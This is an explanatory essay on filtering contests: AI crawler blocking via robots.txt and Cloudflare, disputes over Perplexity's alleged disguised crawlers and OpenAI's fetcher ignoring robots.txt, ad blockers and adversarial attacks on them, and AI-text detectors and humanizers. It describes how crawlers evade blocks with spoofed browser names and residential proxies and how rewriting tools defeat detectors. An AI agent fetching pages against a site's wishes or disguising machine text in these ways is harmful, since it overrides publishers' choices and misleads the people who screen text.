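AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* covers the 10,000 most popular websites, of which 6,368 supplied a readable robots.txt. Of these, 16.8% disallowed GPTBot, but only 6.7% disallowed OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature. Many sites that block GPTBot to refuse training evidently still want to appear in search. Zyte, which sells scraping services, gives a much higher figure in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, perhaps because AnswerIndex counts one crawler at a time.

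AnswerIndex had first reported 25.2% for GPTBot. The whole difference came from 715 sites that AnswerIndex had counted as blocking everything because their servers refused requests for robots.txt. Under the standard, a crawler that is refused the file may request any page on the site, even though some of these sites' owners probably meant to keep all robots out.

A site can also block crawlers at the server. A page request normally names the program that sent it, and the server can return an error to any program that identifies itself as GPTBot. Cloudflare introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers in July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026).

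Blocking by name works only on crawlers that give their real name. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web for researchers, openly identifies its crawler as CCBot, and 17.8% of the sites in AnswerIndex's count disallow it, more than any other crawler. AI companies also train on Common Crawl's archives, which gives publishers a reason to block it. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* objects that this blocking deprives researchers and journalists of a public resource.

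### How often crawlers comply

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and watched how 130 self-declared bots responded over 40 days. The bots complied less often with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. One university's sites may not be typical of the web, but the researchers did not sell blocking tools and so had no such commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

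TollBit, which sells paywalls for bots, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. The figures come from its report for that quarter, part of the same series as *State of the Bots* (2026).

Part of the conflict is over which programs robots.txt covers. When someone asks ChatGPT about a page, the program ChatGPT-User fetches it. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that this program reaches sites that have disallowed it, and that OpenAI explains in its documentation why robots.txt may not stop it. A publisher may consider such a visit a violation, while OpenAI regards it as a user opening a page.

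Compliance rates also leave out any crawler that the researchers can't recognize. If an operator gives its crawler the name of an ordinary browser, the visit may pass as a human reader's, and the measured violation rate falls even though the site is no better protected. These rates therefore measure the behavior of openly declared crawlers better than they measure evasion.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

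The best-known dispute over disguised crawlers involves the answer engine Perplexity. The company said it followed robots.txt, but CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) reports that the developer Robb Knight found it did not, and that in 2024 Wired caught it ignoring the file on Wired's own site and those of other Condé Nast magazines.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers". Cloudflare had bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity described their contents in detail. Cloudflare also said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests came from a program posing as Chrome, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified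 bots and added rules to block the disguised requests.

Perplexity replied that most of the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to it came from BrowserBase, an outside cloud browser service that Perplexity used only occasionally. It also argued that its own fetches weren't crawling, because it opened a page only when a user's question required it and didn't keep the text for training.

Cloudflare's test showed that Perplexity obtained pages that robots.txt had placed off limits. It couldn't show that Perplexity was collecting pages in bulk, because Cloudflare had asked Perplexity about those specific sites. Cloudflare also had a commercial reason to publicize the case, since it had begun a trial of paid crawling a month earlier. But Perplexity's point about users doesn't explain why some requests carried a false browser name, if Perplexity sent those requests. An outsider can't determine who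 sent them without both companies' logs.

Techdirt sides with Perplexity on the principle. Its author uses an AI tool to check articles against their sources, but the tool won't open stories from the New York Times and NBC News. He wants a program to read what he could read himself, not to train a model on it. He worries that if websites are allowed to block any such tool, they may end up blocking the software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

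This is a good argument for treating the two activities differently. But a page earns no more from advertising when a program reads it on someone's behalf than when it is copied for training, so a publisher may reasonably want to refuse both. A publisher can admit personal assistants while keeping out bulk scrapers only if the assistants identify themselves.

### Proxies and resellers

AI companies can also get pages without running their own crawlers. Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that well-funded scrapers can get around Cloudflare by using residential proxies or buying pages someone else has already scraped. A residential proxy sends a request through a home internet connection, so the request seems to come from an ordinary reader, and blocking its address may block a real household.

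Scraping firms share these networks, so it is nearly impossible to tie a crawl to a particular AI company, according to Frederick Jahn of Centinel Analytica. Jahn, who used to reverse-engineer scraping tools, estimates that declared crawlers make up 20–30% of traffic on big news sites, and disguised ones roughly another quarter. His company sells publishers protection against disguised crawlers, and he gave Digiday no method for checking the estimate.

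Publishers have to identify such crawlers by their behavior. A site can test whether a visitor's browser acts like one a person is using, or watch for visitors who open hundreds of articles in order. Jahn recommends a check on the first page load and advises publishers to test any vendor that claims to detect more than 90% of bots.

Even real 90% detection may not protect an article for long. Spammers need to reach each recipient separately, but a scraper needs only one copy of each page. If the site blocks a share *q* of attempts, and each attempt has the same chance regardless of earlier failures, then

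average attempts per page = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*).

At 90% detection, the scraper needs ten attempts per article on average, and at 99% it needs a hundred. At a hypothetical price of a fiftieth of a cent per attempt, copying 1,000 articles would cost $2 at 90% detection and $20 at 99%. A reseller with 20 customers could cover the $20 by charging each of them $1.

A good detector would also notice repeated attempts, so the real cost would be higher. But detection also hurts the publisher. If a site has 500,000 human visits and the detector wrongly challenges 1% of them, readers have to prove they are human on 5,000 visits, and some will leave.

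### Crawlers that serve both search and AI

Publishers have a different reason to hesitate before blocking some crawlers. Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot each collect pages both for search and for training AI models. Cloudflare calls these mixed-use crawlers. Their requests look the same for either purpose, so a server can't block collection for training without also blocking collection for search.

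If a site blocks Googlebot at the server, Google's copy of the site goes out of date, and the site may gradually lose its place in search results. If the site admits Googlebot, it has to rely on Google to honor any limits on how the pages are used. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) argues that this favors established search engines and tempts newer companies to evade blocks in order to catch up. A new AI company has no search traffic to offer in exchange for access.

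### Cloudflare's rules from 2025 to 2026

Cloudflare's default settings matter because many site owners never change them. The company revised them several times in 15 months:

| Date | Change | Effect on Googlebot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Blocks AI crawlers unless the owner allows them | Still admitted |
| 1 July 2026 | Separates search, training and agents; announces stricter rules for September | To be blocked wherever a site blocks training |
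| 21 August 2026 | Offers a no-training request in robots.txt as an alternative to a block | Admitted, if Google meets disclosure conditions |
| 15 September 2026 | Brings the new rules into force | Admitted under "Disallow AI Training", shut out under "Block" |

Before July 2025, Cloudflare let AI crawlers into its customers' sites by default. Afterwards, CJR explains, crawlers needed the site owner's permission. But the block covered only AI-only crawlers. Cloudflare exempted Googlebot and the other mixed-use crawlers because blocking them could have reduced its customers' search traffic.

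AI companies kept trying to crawl sites after the change. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* cites a Cloudflare report in which training rose from roughly 20% of crawler requests in spring 2025 to a majority by mid-2026. Requests from agents, programs that act for a person in real time, rose by more than 1,700% in a year. These figures include requests that Cloudflare blocked. Some of the rise in training may also reflect new labels, since Cloudflare began listing every purpose of crawlers that have more than one.

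In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would judge each mixed-use crawler by the strictest rule that applied to any of its purposes, so a site that blocked training would also block Googlebot. By default, new domains would block training crawlers and agents on pages with ads, but admit search crawlers. Cloudflare reasoned that an ad shows that the owner wants a person to see the page. The defaults would also cover existing free customers who had never changed their settings, according to Constantin (2026), *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*.

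The threat to Googlebot was partly a bargaining position. Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, told Digiday that the company had delayed the change so it could talk to Google. Cloudflare wanted sites to be able to stay in search without giving their content away.

### The September arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft

The compromise came in two steps. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first, a feature that writes a site's robots.txt from its Cloudflare settings and keeps the list of crawlers up to date. Cloudflare says some crawlers use a mismatch between a site's robots.txt and its actual blocks as an excuse to ignore the file or get around the blocks. Cloudflare also set four disclosure conditions that the operator of a mixed-use crawler must meet to keep its access to sites that refuse training.

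Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), published on 15 September, presents the result as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. A site that chooses "Disallow AI Training" still admits the three companies' crawlers, which Cloudflare labels "Accountable", but asks them in robots.txt not to train on its pages. The same setting blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The stricter "Block" setting now also stops mixed-use crawlers, even for search. Rijo (2026) points out in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that once an Accountable crawler has fetched a page, what happens to it depends on the operator keeping its word.

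For the crawlers that publishers would lose most by blocking, Cloudflare went back to the principle behind robots.txt, a request that the operator agrees to follow. Cloudflare also publishes what each operator does, and an operator that loses its good standing risks losing access to more than 20% of web domains. But this threat is weaker against Google than against a small company, because Cloudflare's customers would be harmed if Googlebot stopped crawling their sites.

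Publishers gained less from the arrangement than the setting's name suggests. According to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026), Google and Apple already honor training opt-outs, and Microsoft aims to have Bing support the robots.txt rule in early 2027. The setting also covers only training. Cloudflare counts collecting pages to answer later questions as search, so the setting doesn't cover collection for AI Overviews, the use with the best evidence of lost clicks. Cloudflare has added a signal that sites can use to request excerpts with links instead of full summaries, but compliance is voluntary, as it is with the training opt-out.

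When the rules took effect, 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked training and under 1% blocked search. Cloudflare turned the existing training blocks into the new robots.txt request. Two months later, between 19 and 25 November, the share of popular sites across the web disallowing any given AI crawler changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in AnswerIndex's counts. Six days is too short to show a slow trend, and the counts exclude server-level blocks.

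Some large publishers are still tightening their rules. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that the Journal now disallows bots by default, while bot traffic rivals traffic from human readers. A site with this policy lists the crawlers it allows, so it no longer has to discover and disallow each new AI crawler. An undeclared crawler can ignore this list as easily as a list of disallowed crawlers.

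### A common standard for preferences

Companies have their own vocabularies for these rules. Google has one label for refusing AI training, and Cloudflare has its own signals for search, training and reuse. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which made robots.txt a formal standard, set up a working group in early 2025 to replace these vocabularies with a common one. One draft defines the uses a publisher can allow or refuse, and another explains how to attach those choices to a page, in robots.txt or in a line the server sends with the page.

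The group had hoped to finish by August 2025 but missed that date because participants disagreed about how to define the categories. Defining them is difficult when a search engine answers questions with generated text, since a publisher might want to allow the links but not the answer.

A common standard would make it harder for a company to claim that it misunderstood a publisher's wishes. It would leave compliance voluntary.

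### What blocking costs news publishers

Zhao and Berman found evidence that disallowing AI crawlers reduced large publishers' traffic. They studied 30 news sites, including CNN, the New York Times and the BBC, using three sources of traffic data. SimilarWeb and Semrush estimate visits to websites, and Comscore records what a panel of American households views on desktop computers. For each site, the researchers found the week in which its robots.txt first disallowed an AI crawler.

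Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares sites that had just blocked with sites that hadn't yet done so or never did:

effect of blocking = change at sites that blocked − change at sites that had not blocked.

If traffic fell by 10% at the first group and by 3% at the second over the same weeks, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 7%. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without any blocking. Here are the estimates for the first six weeks, converted to percentages:

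| Publishers and data source | Estimated effect on weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Largest, SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Largest, Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Largest, Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |
| Ranks 51–100, Semrush | −3.4% | −13.2% to +7.5% |
| Ranks 101–500, Semrush | +1.7% | −9.3% to +13.9% |

For a site the size of CNN, which had 6.75 billion visits in 2023, a 7% loss would be about 9 million visits a week.

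Zhao and Berman found that the two groups had similar trends before the blocking began, and that a recent fall in traffic didn't predict which sites would block. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 made no other changes to robots.txt around that time. When the researchers gave these sites random blocking dates instead of the real ones, none of 50 trials produced as large a loss.

Still, the evidence is weaker than the agreement among the three sources suggests. They measure largely the same sites over the same weeks, so a coincidence in timing would affect all three. Only one of the three intervals excludes zero. Six of the 30 sites never blocked AI crawlers, so few sites were left for comparison once most of the others had. The estimated loss also becomes statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks.

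The speed of the loss is also puzzling. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But when CNN edits its robots.txt, that doesn't remove its articles from what a language model has already learned. Blocking a training crawler should matter mainly when a later model comes out, which usually takes longer than six weeks. Blocking could affect chatbots that fetch live pages sooner, though these sent publishers few visitors at the time. Blocking may have hurt traffic, but how much and why remain uncertain.

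The study found no clear effect in either direction for smaller publishers. Its data end before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, so it doesn't show what publishers now lose by blocking. It also measures requests in robots.txt, which some crawlers may have ignored, so a successful block at the server could have a larger effect.

An anecdote in Techdirt is consistent with the main result. The search consultant Ash Nallawalla investigated why an AI platform named obscure competitors instead of his company's leading brand. He found that the company had been blocking CCBot for years, and it then changed its policy. Some news publishers also removed their blocks in 2024. Zhao and Berman note that others may accept a temporary loss of traffic in order to bargain for payment later.

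### How the contest differs from spam

Several premises hold for disguised scrapers much as they do for spam: a copy keeps its value, operators can change the names and addresses that blocks rely on, and they see at once when a server refuses a request.

Evading a publisher's blocks is more likely to be worthwhile for fresh or exclusive pages than for old ones that resemble many others. Techdirt guesses that even its own archive of more than 80,000 articles is worth little to a model trained on billions of documents. An answer engine that needs this morning's news has few substitutes for it. Blocking also benefits some publishers more than others. It saves money for a site with heavy server bills from crawling, but a large news site may lose readers.

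The biggest difference from spam is that many crawler operators are known companies. A spammer who loses a domain can buy another, but OpenAI or Google can't easily abandon its name. A known company can lose its verified status across Cloudflare's network, face bad publicity or be sued. These risks give it a reason to declare its crawlers and negotiate, as the September arrangement shows. They don't guarantee that it will follow publishers' instructions, since OpenAI can openly maintain that robots.txt may not apply to its page fetcher.

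The same pressure also gives a company a reason to buy pages from a reseller instead of crawling them itself. A block that stops declared crawlers can therefore send business to resellers with no reputation to protect.

Jahn hopes to make scraping so unreliable and expensive that the resellers are drawn into a technical arms race and AI companies eventually seek licences from publishers. He doesn't expect to stop every scraper. His strategy works only if publishers can afford the race for longer than the resellers can.

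## Two kinds of filter: ad blockers and detectors of machine-written text

OpenAI and Google can't easily abandon their names, which gives websites leverage over them that mail providers never had over spammers. Perhaps a filter can keep its advantage whenever it relies on something the other side can't give up. Ads and machine-written text are two tests of this idea. An ad has to be noticed to work, so it must keep some feature that a person, and perhaps a blocker, can recognize. But someone who hands in a chatbot's essay doesn't need it to keep any sign that a chatbot wrote it.

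### Pop-up windows

In the late 1990s, websites began to show ads in new browser windows that opened by themselves. A page can't open a window without the browser's help, so browser makers added a rule that a window opens only if the user has just clicked or pressed a key. Because the browser itself detects clicks, a page can't convincingly fake one. Opera and Mozilla offered pop-up blocking in the early 2000s, and Microsoft turned it on by default in Internet Explorer in 2004.

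The rule has worked for more than twenty years, but only against the windows it was meant to stop. Browsers control whether a window opens, but advertisers had other ways to show ads. Some sites responded by opening an ad when the visitor clicked anywhere on the page. Others put the ad in a box over the text, which doesn't require a new window. A browser can't simply forbid such boxes, because login forms and cookie notices use the same technique.

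Browser makers competed for users and had little to lose by blocking pop-ups. That is less true of ads in general.

### The case for ad blockers winning

Most ad blockers rely on lists of the web addresses and page elements that ads use, called filter lists. Volunteers added about 21,600 rules to EasyList, the best-known list, in 2015 and removed about 10,000. A publisher can get past a rule by moving the ad to a new address, so many people expected this contest to escalate forever.

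Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, disagreed. They divided the contest into three smaller ones:

1. The blocker looks for ads, and the publisher disguises them.
2. The publisher looks for signs of a blocker, and the blocker hides them.
3. The blocker disables the publisher's detection code, and the publisher disguises that code.

They argued that users have a lasting advantage in these contests for two reasons. First, the law in the United States and the European Union requires ads to be recognizable to people. A blocker could therefore ignore addresses and page code and look for what a reader sees, such as the word "Sponsored" or the AdChoices icon that many advertisers use. To evade such a blocker, an advertiser would have to change a labeling standard instead of an address. Second, the user controls the browser. A blocker runs with more power than the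 code on a page, so it can give that code false answers, and the page can't switch it off.

Facebook had just shown how easily a publisher could defeat filter lists. In August 2016, it changed its pages so that the outer code of an ad looked the same as that of an ordinary post. Adblock Plus found a way around this within days, but Facebook changed its code again, and Adblock Plus still could not block ads in the news feed when Storey and colleagues wrote. They cite an estimate that the move helped Facebook's desktop advertising revenue grow by about $1 billion a year.

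Their own program, which searched for the visible label, identified all 50 Facebook ads in a test. On news sites, it found 208 of 212 ads with the AdChoices icon and wrongly identified three other items as ads. Another prototype blocked ads on 50 sites that tried to detect blockers, and none of them detected it. These are good results, but publishers hadn't yet had a reason to respond to either program. The legal requirement to disclose ads was also not a fully reliable aid, since 37 of 173 ads in another sample had no disclosure.

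### Fooling the blocker but not the reader

An ad has to be recognizable to people, but it doesn't have to be recognizable to software. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) built the attacks in *AdVersarial* on this difference. They point out that Facebook kept the word "Sponsored" looking the same to readers while making the code that produced it increasingly complicated. The ad blocker uBlock Origin, which searched the code for the word, kept missing it.

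A blocker can avoid this problem by examining a picture of the finished page. But an attacker can then use adversarial examples, which are images altered so that people barely notice the change but software misclassifies them. Tramèr and colleagues made such images for seven visual detectors and fooled all of them. For detectors that examine whole pages, they found a single pattern that worked on almost any combination of website and ad, so a publisher wouldn't need to prepare each ad separately.

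The attacker also has more time. Anyone can download a blocker and spend weeks looking for its weaknesses, while the blocker has to check each page almost instantly. The attacks can also harm other people. In one demonstration, a user posted an altered image on Facebook that caused a blocker to hide somebody else's ordinary post.

This work removes the guarantee that Storey and colleagues had hoped for. An ad has to be visible to people, but the blocker measures something slightly different, which the ad can do without. The work doesn't show that blockers must lose, because its detectors were early ones and newer image models recognize ads much better.

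Ads are also harder to block when they are merged with the content. A filter list works best when the ad comes from a separate address, but a video service can splice ads into the same stream as the program. The blocker then has to recognize the ad as it plays. Tramèr and colleagues tested a program that did this for radio, and fooled it with changes to the sound that listeners couldn't hear. Even a perfect detector might only be able to replace the ad with silence, since the service can withhold the rest of the program until the ad would have ended.

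### Who controls the browser

Storey and colleagues acknowledged that browser makers that depend on advertising revenue might not welcome ad blockers. They expected competition to solve this, because users could switch to a browser whose maker did.

Google, which makes most of its money from ads, also makes Chrome, the most popular browser. Under Chrome's older rules, an extension could examine each request a page made and decide whether to stop it. Under the newer rules, called Manifest V3, the extension mostly has to give Chrome a list of instructions in advance, and Chrome limits the list's length. Google says this improves privacy, security and speed. The change also makes it harder for blockers to respond to new tricks. Google finished removing the older extensions in 2025, including the full version of uBlock Origin, whose developer offers a simpler version for Chrome. Firefox kept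 the older method, and Brave has a built-in blocker.

The maker of an ad blocker can also have a reason to let ads through. Since 2011, Adblock Plus has by default shown ads that meet its standards for being unobtrusive. Most sites pay nothing for this, but large companies pay a fee, normally 30% of the additional revenue. An advertiser who would earn $100 from such ads keeps $70 by paying, so evading the filter is better only if it costs less than $30. Payment can therefore end the contest for some ads, and users can still block them all. But the company now earns more when more ads get through, and it can charge the fee only because its filter blocks ads it hasn't approved.

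In 2026 neither side has won. People who choose their browser with care can still remove most ads from ordinary websites, and Chrome users can remove many of them. Blockers do worse inside social media feeds and video streams, where the company that sells the ads also controls how they reach the reader. Most phone apps don't accept extensions at all. The user's control over the software thus seems to matter at least as much as the ad's visibility, and a company can take away some of that control by moving people into its own app. (Publishers have also taken blockers to court.)

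### A limit on detecting machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text gives each text a score, and its user decides how high the score must be to count as "AI". A lower threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

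Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on this area. Let *T* be the distance between human and machine text. It is 0 if people and the model produce every possible text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. Whatever the threshold, the share of machine text that a detector catches can't exceed the share of human text it wrongly flags by more than *T*:

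share caught ≤ share wrongly flagged + *T*.

Averaging this limit over all rates of false accusation, and remembering that no detector can catch more than 100%, gives

area ≤ 1/2 + *T* − *T*²/2.

If *T* = 0.2, the area is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a false accusation rate of 1%, the best possible detector would catch no more than 21% of machine text. A detector could catch 90% at that rate only if *T* were at least 0.89.

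The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't determine how large *T* is. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that *T* would shrink as models improved, and found that text from larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, was closer to human text than text from smaller versions. They said their argument was hard to test precisely because nobody can list all possible texts and their probabilities.

### The reply: collect more text

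Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, but apply it to collections of texts from the same source. Unless human and machine text are statistically identical, *T* approaches 1 as the detector sees more texts from that source.

Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 60% of a model's texts and 40% of people's, and nothing else distinguishes them. For a single text, *T* is 0.2. If a social media account has posted 25 independent texts, the detector can check whether the habit appears in more than half of them.

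| Texts from one source | Distance *T* | Upper limit on the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

By their estimate, the number of texts needed grows with 1/*T*², so halving *T*, the distance for a single text, means about four times as many texts are needed. A longer text can help in the same way, though its sentences aren't independent of one another.

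This can help someone trying to identify a network of automated accounts, but not a teacher with one short essay. It also requires the texts to be all human-written or all machine-written, and an account can mix the two.

A university that checks several essays per applicant also has to combine the results into one judgment. If it rejects an applicant whenever any of four essays triggers an alarm, and each human-written essay has a 1% chance of doing so, it will reject almost 4% of honest applicants. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this pattern in real applications from before ChatGPT, where false alarm rates were very low per essay but higher per applicant. For the detector GPTZero, the rate per essay was also about ten times higher with a looser threshold that counted "mixed" verdicts as AI.

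### Detectors on ordinary machine text

Commercial detectors now work much better on ordinary chatbot text than the example with *T* = 0.2 suggests. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages and machine-written counterparts from four models. Even on short reviews, the worst of the three flagged less than 3% of the human texts, and Pangram, the best, flagged less than 1% of them and missed at most 2% of the machine texts.

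The research institute Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on passages of about 500 words, some written by people before 2022 and others by three recent models. The models wrote some of their passages from only a basic request, such as to write a story about a lost dog. For the rest, they saw five passages by a real author and imitated the style.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine text missed | Imitations missed |
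|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Applying Sadasivan's limit in reverse gives an estimate of *T* from these results. Pangram caught all the plain machine text without flagging any human writing, so *T* must be close to 1 for texts like these. For the imitations, it must be around 0.9 or higher. The models have improved greatly since GPT-2, but their usual style is still easy to tell from human writing.

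One reason may be that chatbots receive further training after they learn to predict text. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites research in which commercial detectors classified text from models without this training as human. A capable model therefore doesn't have to sound like a chatbot, and someone who wants to avoid detection can ask it not to or use a model that doesn't.

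### Rewriting text to avoid detection

"Humanizers" are programs that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Sadasivan and colleagues ran an early test of this approach on watermarked text. A watermark is a hidden pattern, created by making a model choose words from a secret list more often, and it is designed to raise *T*. At a false accusation rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.3% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing and 9.7% after another model had paraphrased them repeatedly.

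In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran machine-written text through the humanizer StealthGPT. Pangram still caught most of it, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most cases. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that both detectors missed more than 96% of machine-made versions of scientific abstracts after a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, had rewritten them.

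A humanizer's success may not last, either. In a public comparison in October 2026, which Wang and colleagues analyzed, seven commercial detectors rated the output of Undetectable AI only 13% likely to be human, on average. The most successful of the eleven tools reached 96%. The texts and the set of detectors differed from those of Karr and colleagues, so this doesn't prove that the detectors had caught up, but it fits the continuing arms race between detectors, models and humanizers that Jabarian and Imas predicted.

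Rewriting text to evade detectors also makes it less accurate. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived the rewriting. Every commercial tool changed or lost at least one in 35–65% of the documents that had any. Many of the changed quotations were only sample phrases, but even with quotations excluded, ten of the eleven tools altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents.

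A wrong date can be embarrassing in a student's essay and costly in a business report, while the owner of a thousand junk web pages may not care. Some evaders therefore need accurate text, though a careful one can correct the mistakes by hand. Humanizers may also be getting more accurate. A free one kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in government texts, and the best of five detectors caught only 57% of its output when set to flag 5% of human texts. The commercial tools worked on other material, so the results aren't directly comparable.

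### False accusations

Older human writing rarely triggers the best detectors. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015 that Karr and colleagues tested. But when a model had improved only the wording of these abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

These are errors if a university allows students to polish their English with AI and then treats the score as proof of cheating, but not if the question is only whether a model was used on the text. At such a university, an honest student who uses AI for editing may be more likely to be accused than one who has it write everything and then uses a humanizer. The models did, however, rewrite more freely than a grammar checker would.

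Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) report in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* that the AI conference NeurIPS screened one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, without review. In their own test, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. At that rate, screening a track of about 970 papers would probably lead to no false accusations of authors who hadn't used AI, and to only about one at the upper end of the margin of error. But whole papers may differ from old abstracts, and the calculation leaves out authors who used a model only for editing.

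### New models change the task

Nakajima and Mizuno also had 23 models, released between 2023 and 2026, rewrite scientific abstracts. The share of rewrites that Pangram labeled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Newer models weren't consistently harder to detect.

The researchers also trained their own detectors, set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, to measure how new models affect screening. A detector trained only on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites. But it caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

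Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly all the machine-written text but also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on text from all the models flagged only 0.8% of the human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

This is a burden for defenders, but it isn't in itself an arms race, because nothing suggests that Meta changed its model's vocabulary to defeat detectors. Makers of humanizers do respond to detectors, and detector companies have to keep up with both kinds of change.

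### Clarkesworld and the institutions that receive the text

In 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting submissions because machine-written stories were overwhelming its editors. As far as they could tell, many people had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and sent in whatever came out. The magazine later reopened, saying it had an adequate way to separate these stories from human ones. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who describe the case in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), note that nobody knows how long that method will keep working.

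The tests suggest why it could work for a while. People who submit a chatbot's first attempt are making little effort, and detectors catch nearly all such text. Fiction was also the easiest category for the detectors in Epoch AI's test. Each missed at most one of 99 plain machine-written passages and at most five of 99 imitations. The choice of detector still matters to human authors, since Originality.ai flagged 10% of their fiction and the other two flagged none. A magazine that receives 1,000 human stories could wrongly reject about 100 of them using Originality.ai, and very few using either of the others.

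Schneier and Sanders are more pessimistic about the long run. They doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human writing from machine writing, and expect that "the defensive AI will never achieve supremacy". Courts, legislators, newspapers, employers and scientific journals also receive large volumes of machine-written text, and many already use AI to sort submissions. Search engines have the same trouble with mass-produced pages. Nobody can switch the technology off, since capable models can run on a laptop, so institutions may have to accept a continuing contest.

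Schneier and Sanders therefore care more about what a text is for than about who wrote it. They welcome AI that helps a scientist write in a second language or a citizen write to a legislator, help that wealthier people could always pay for. They object when a lobbyist uses it to send hundreds of letters that appear to come from different citizens. A detector can't tell these uses apart, because the same model may have written both. The legislator would have to check whether the people exist and agree with their letters, and the lobbyist can't pass that check by rewording the letters.

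Magazines that want only human work have a harder problem, because they need to know whether a person wrote each submission. Schneier and Sanders think these magazines will have to limit submissions to authors they trust. That would spare editors from judging every text by its style, but it would also shut out unknown writers, whom open submissions are meant to help.

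## Ending a race by removing the incentive

Spam filters, ad blockers and text detectors make successes rarer. Removing the incentive instead lowers *V*, the payoff from each success, so that evading a filter brings little gain. If no bank will collect the customer's money, a spammer earns nothing even from a message that arrives and persuades somebody to buy.

Removing the incentive works best when honest people don't depend on the same payoff. Clarkesworld could discourage chatbot stories by no longer paying for fiction, but it would also lose its authors. Counterfeiters are an easier target, because they need card payments and the card networks already forbid their sales.

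### Following the money from spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the hardest part of the spam business to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, partly from anti-spam companies and partly from botnet software they ran themselves. Their programs visited the advertised sites, grouped similar pages, and picked out shops selling drugs, fake luxury goods or pirated software. The shops used 69,002 domains but belonged to only 45 affiliate programs. An affiliate program supplies the shop, takes the payments and arranges delivery, while the spammers who bring in customers typically earn 30–50% of each sale.

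One sale could involve suppliers in six countries. On 27 October, the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. The email's link used a domain from a Russian registrar, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the order arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

The researchers tried to buy something from every major program. Of their 120 attempts, 76 received authorization and 56 ended in a completed payment. Card records showed which bank had acted for each shop. Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. (That is a share of spam, not of sales, since the researchers couldn't see how much each shop sold. It also assumes that all of a program's shops used the same bank, which was true with two exceptions.)

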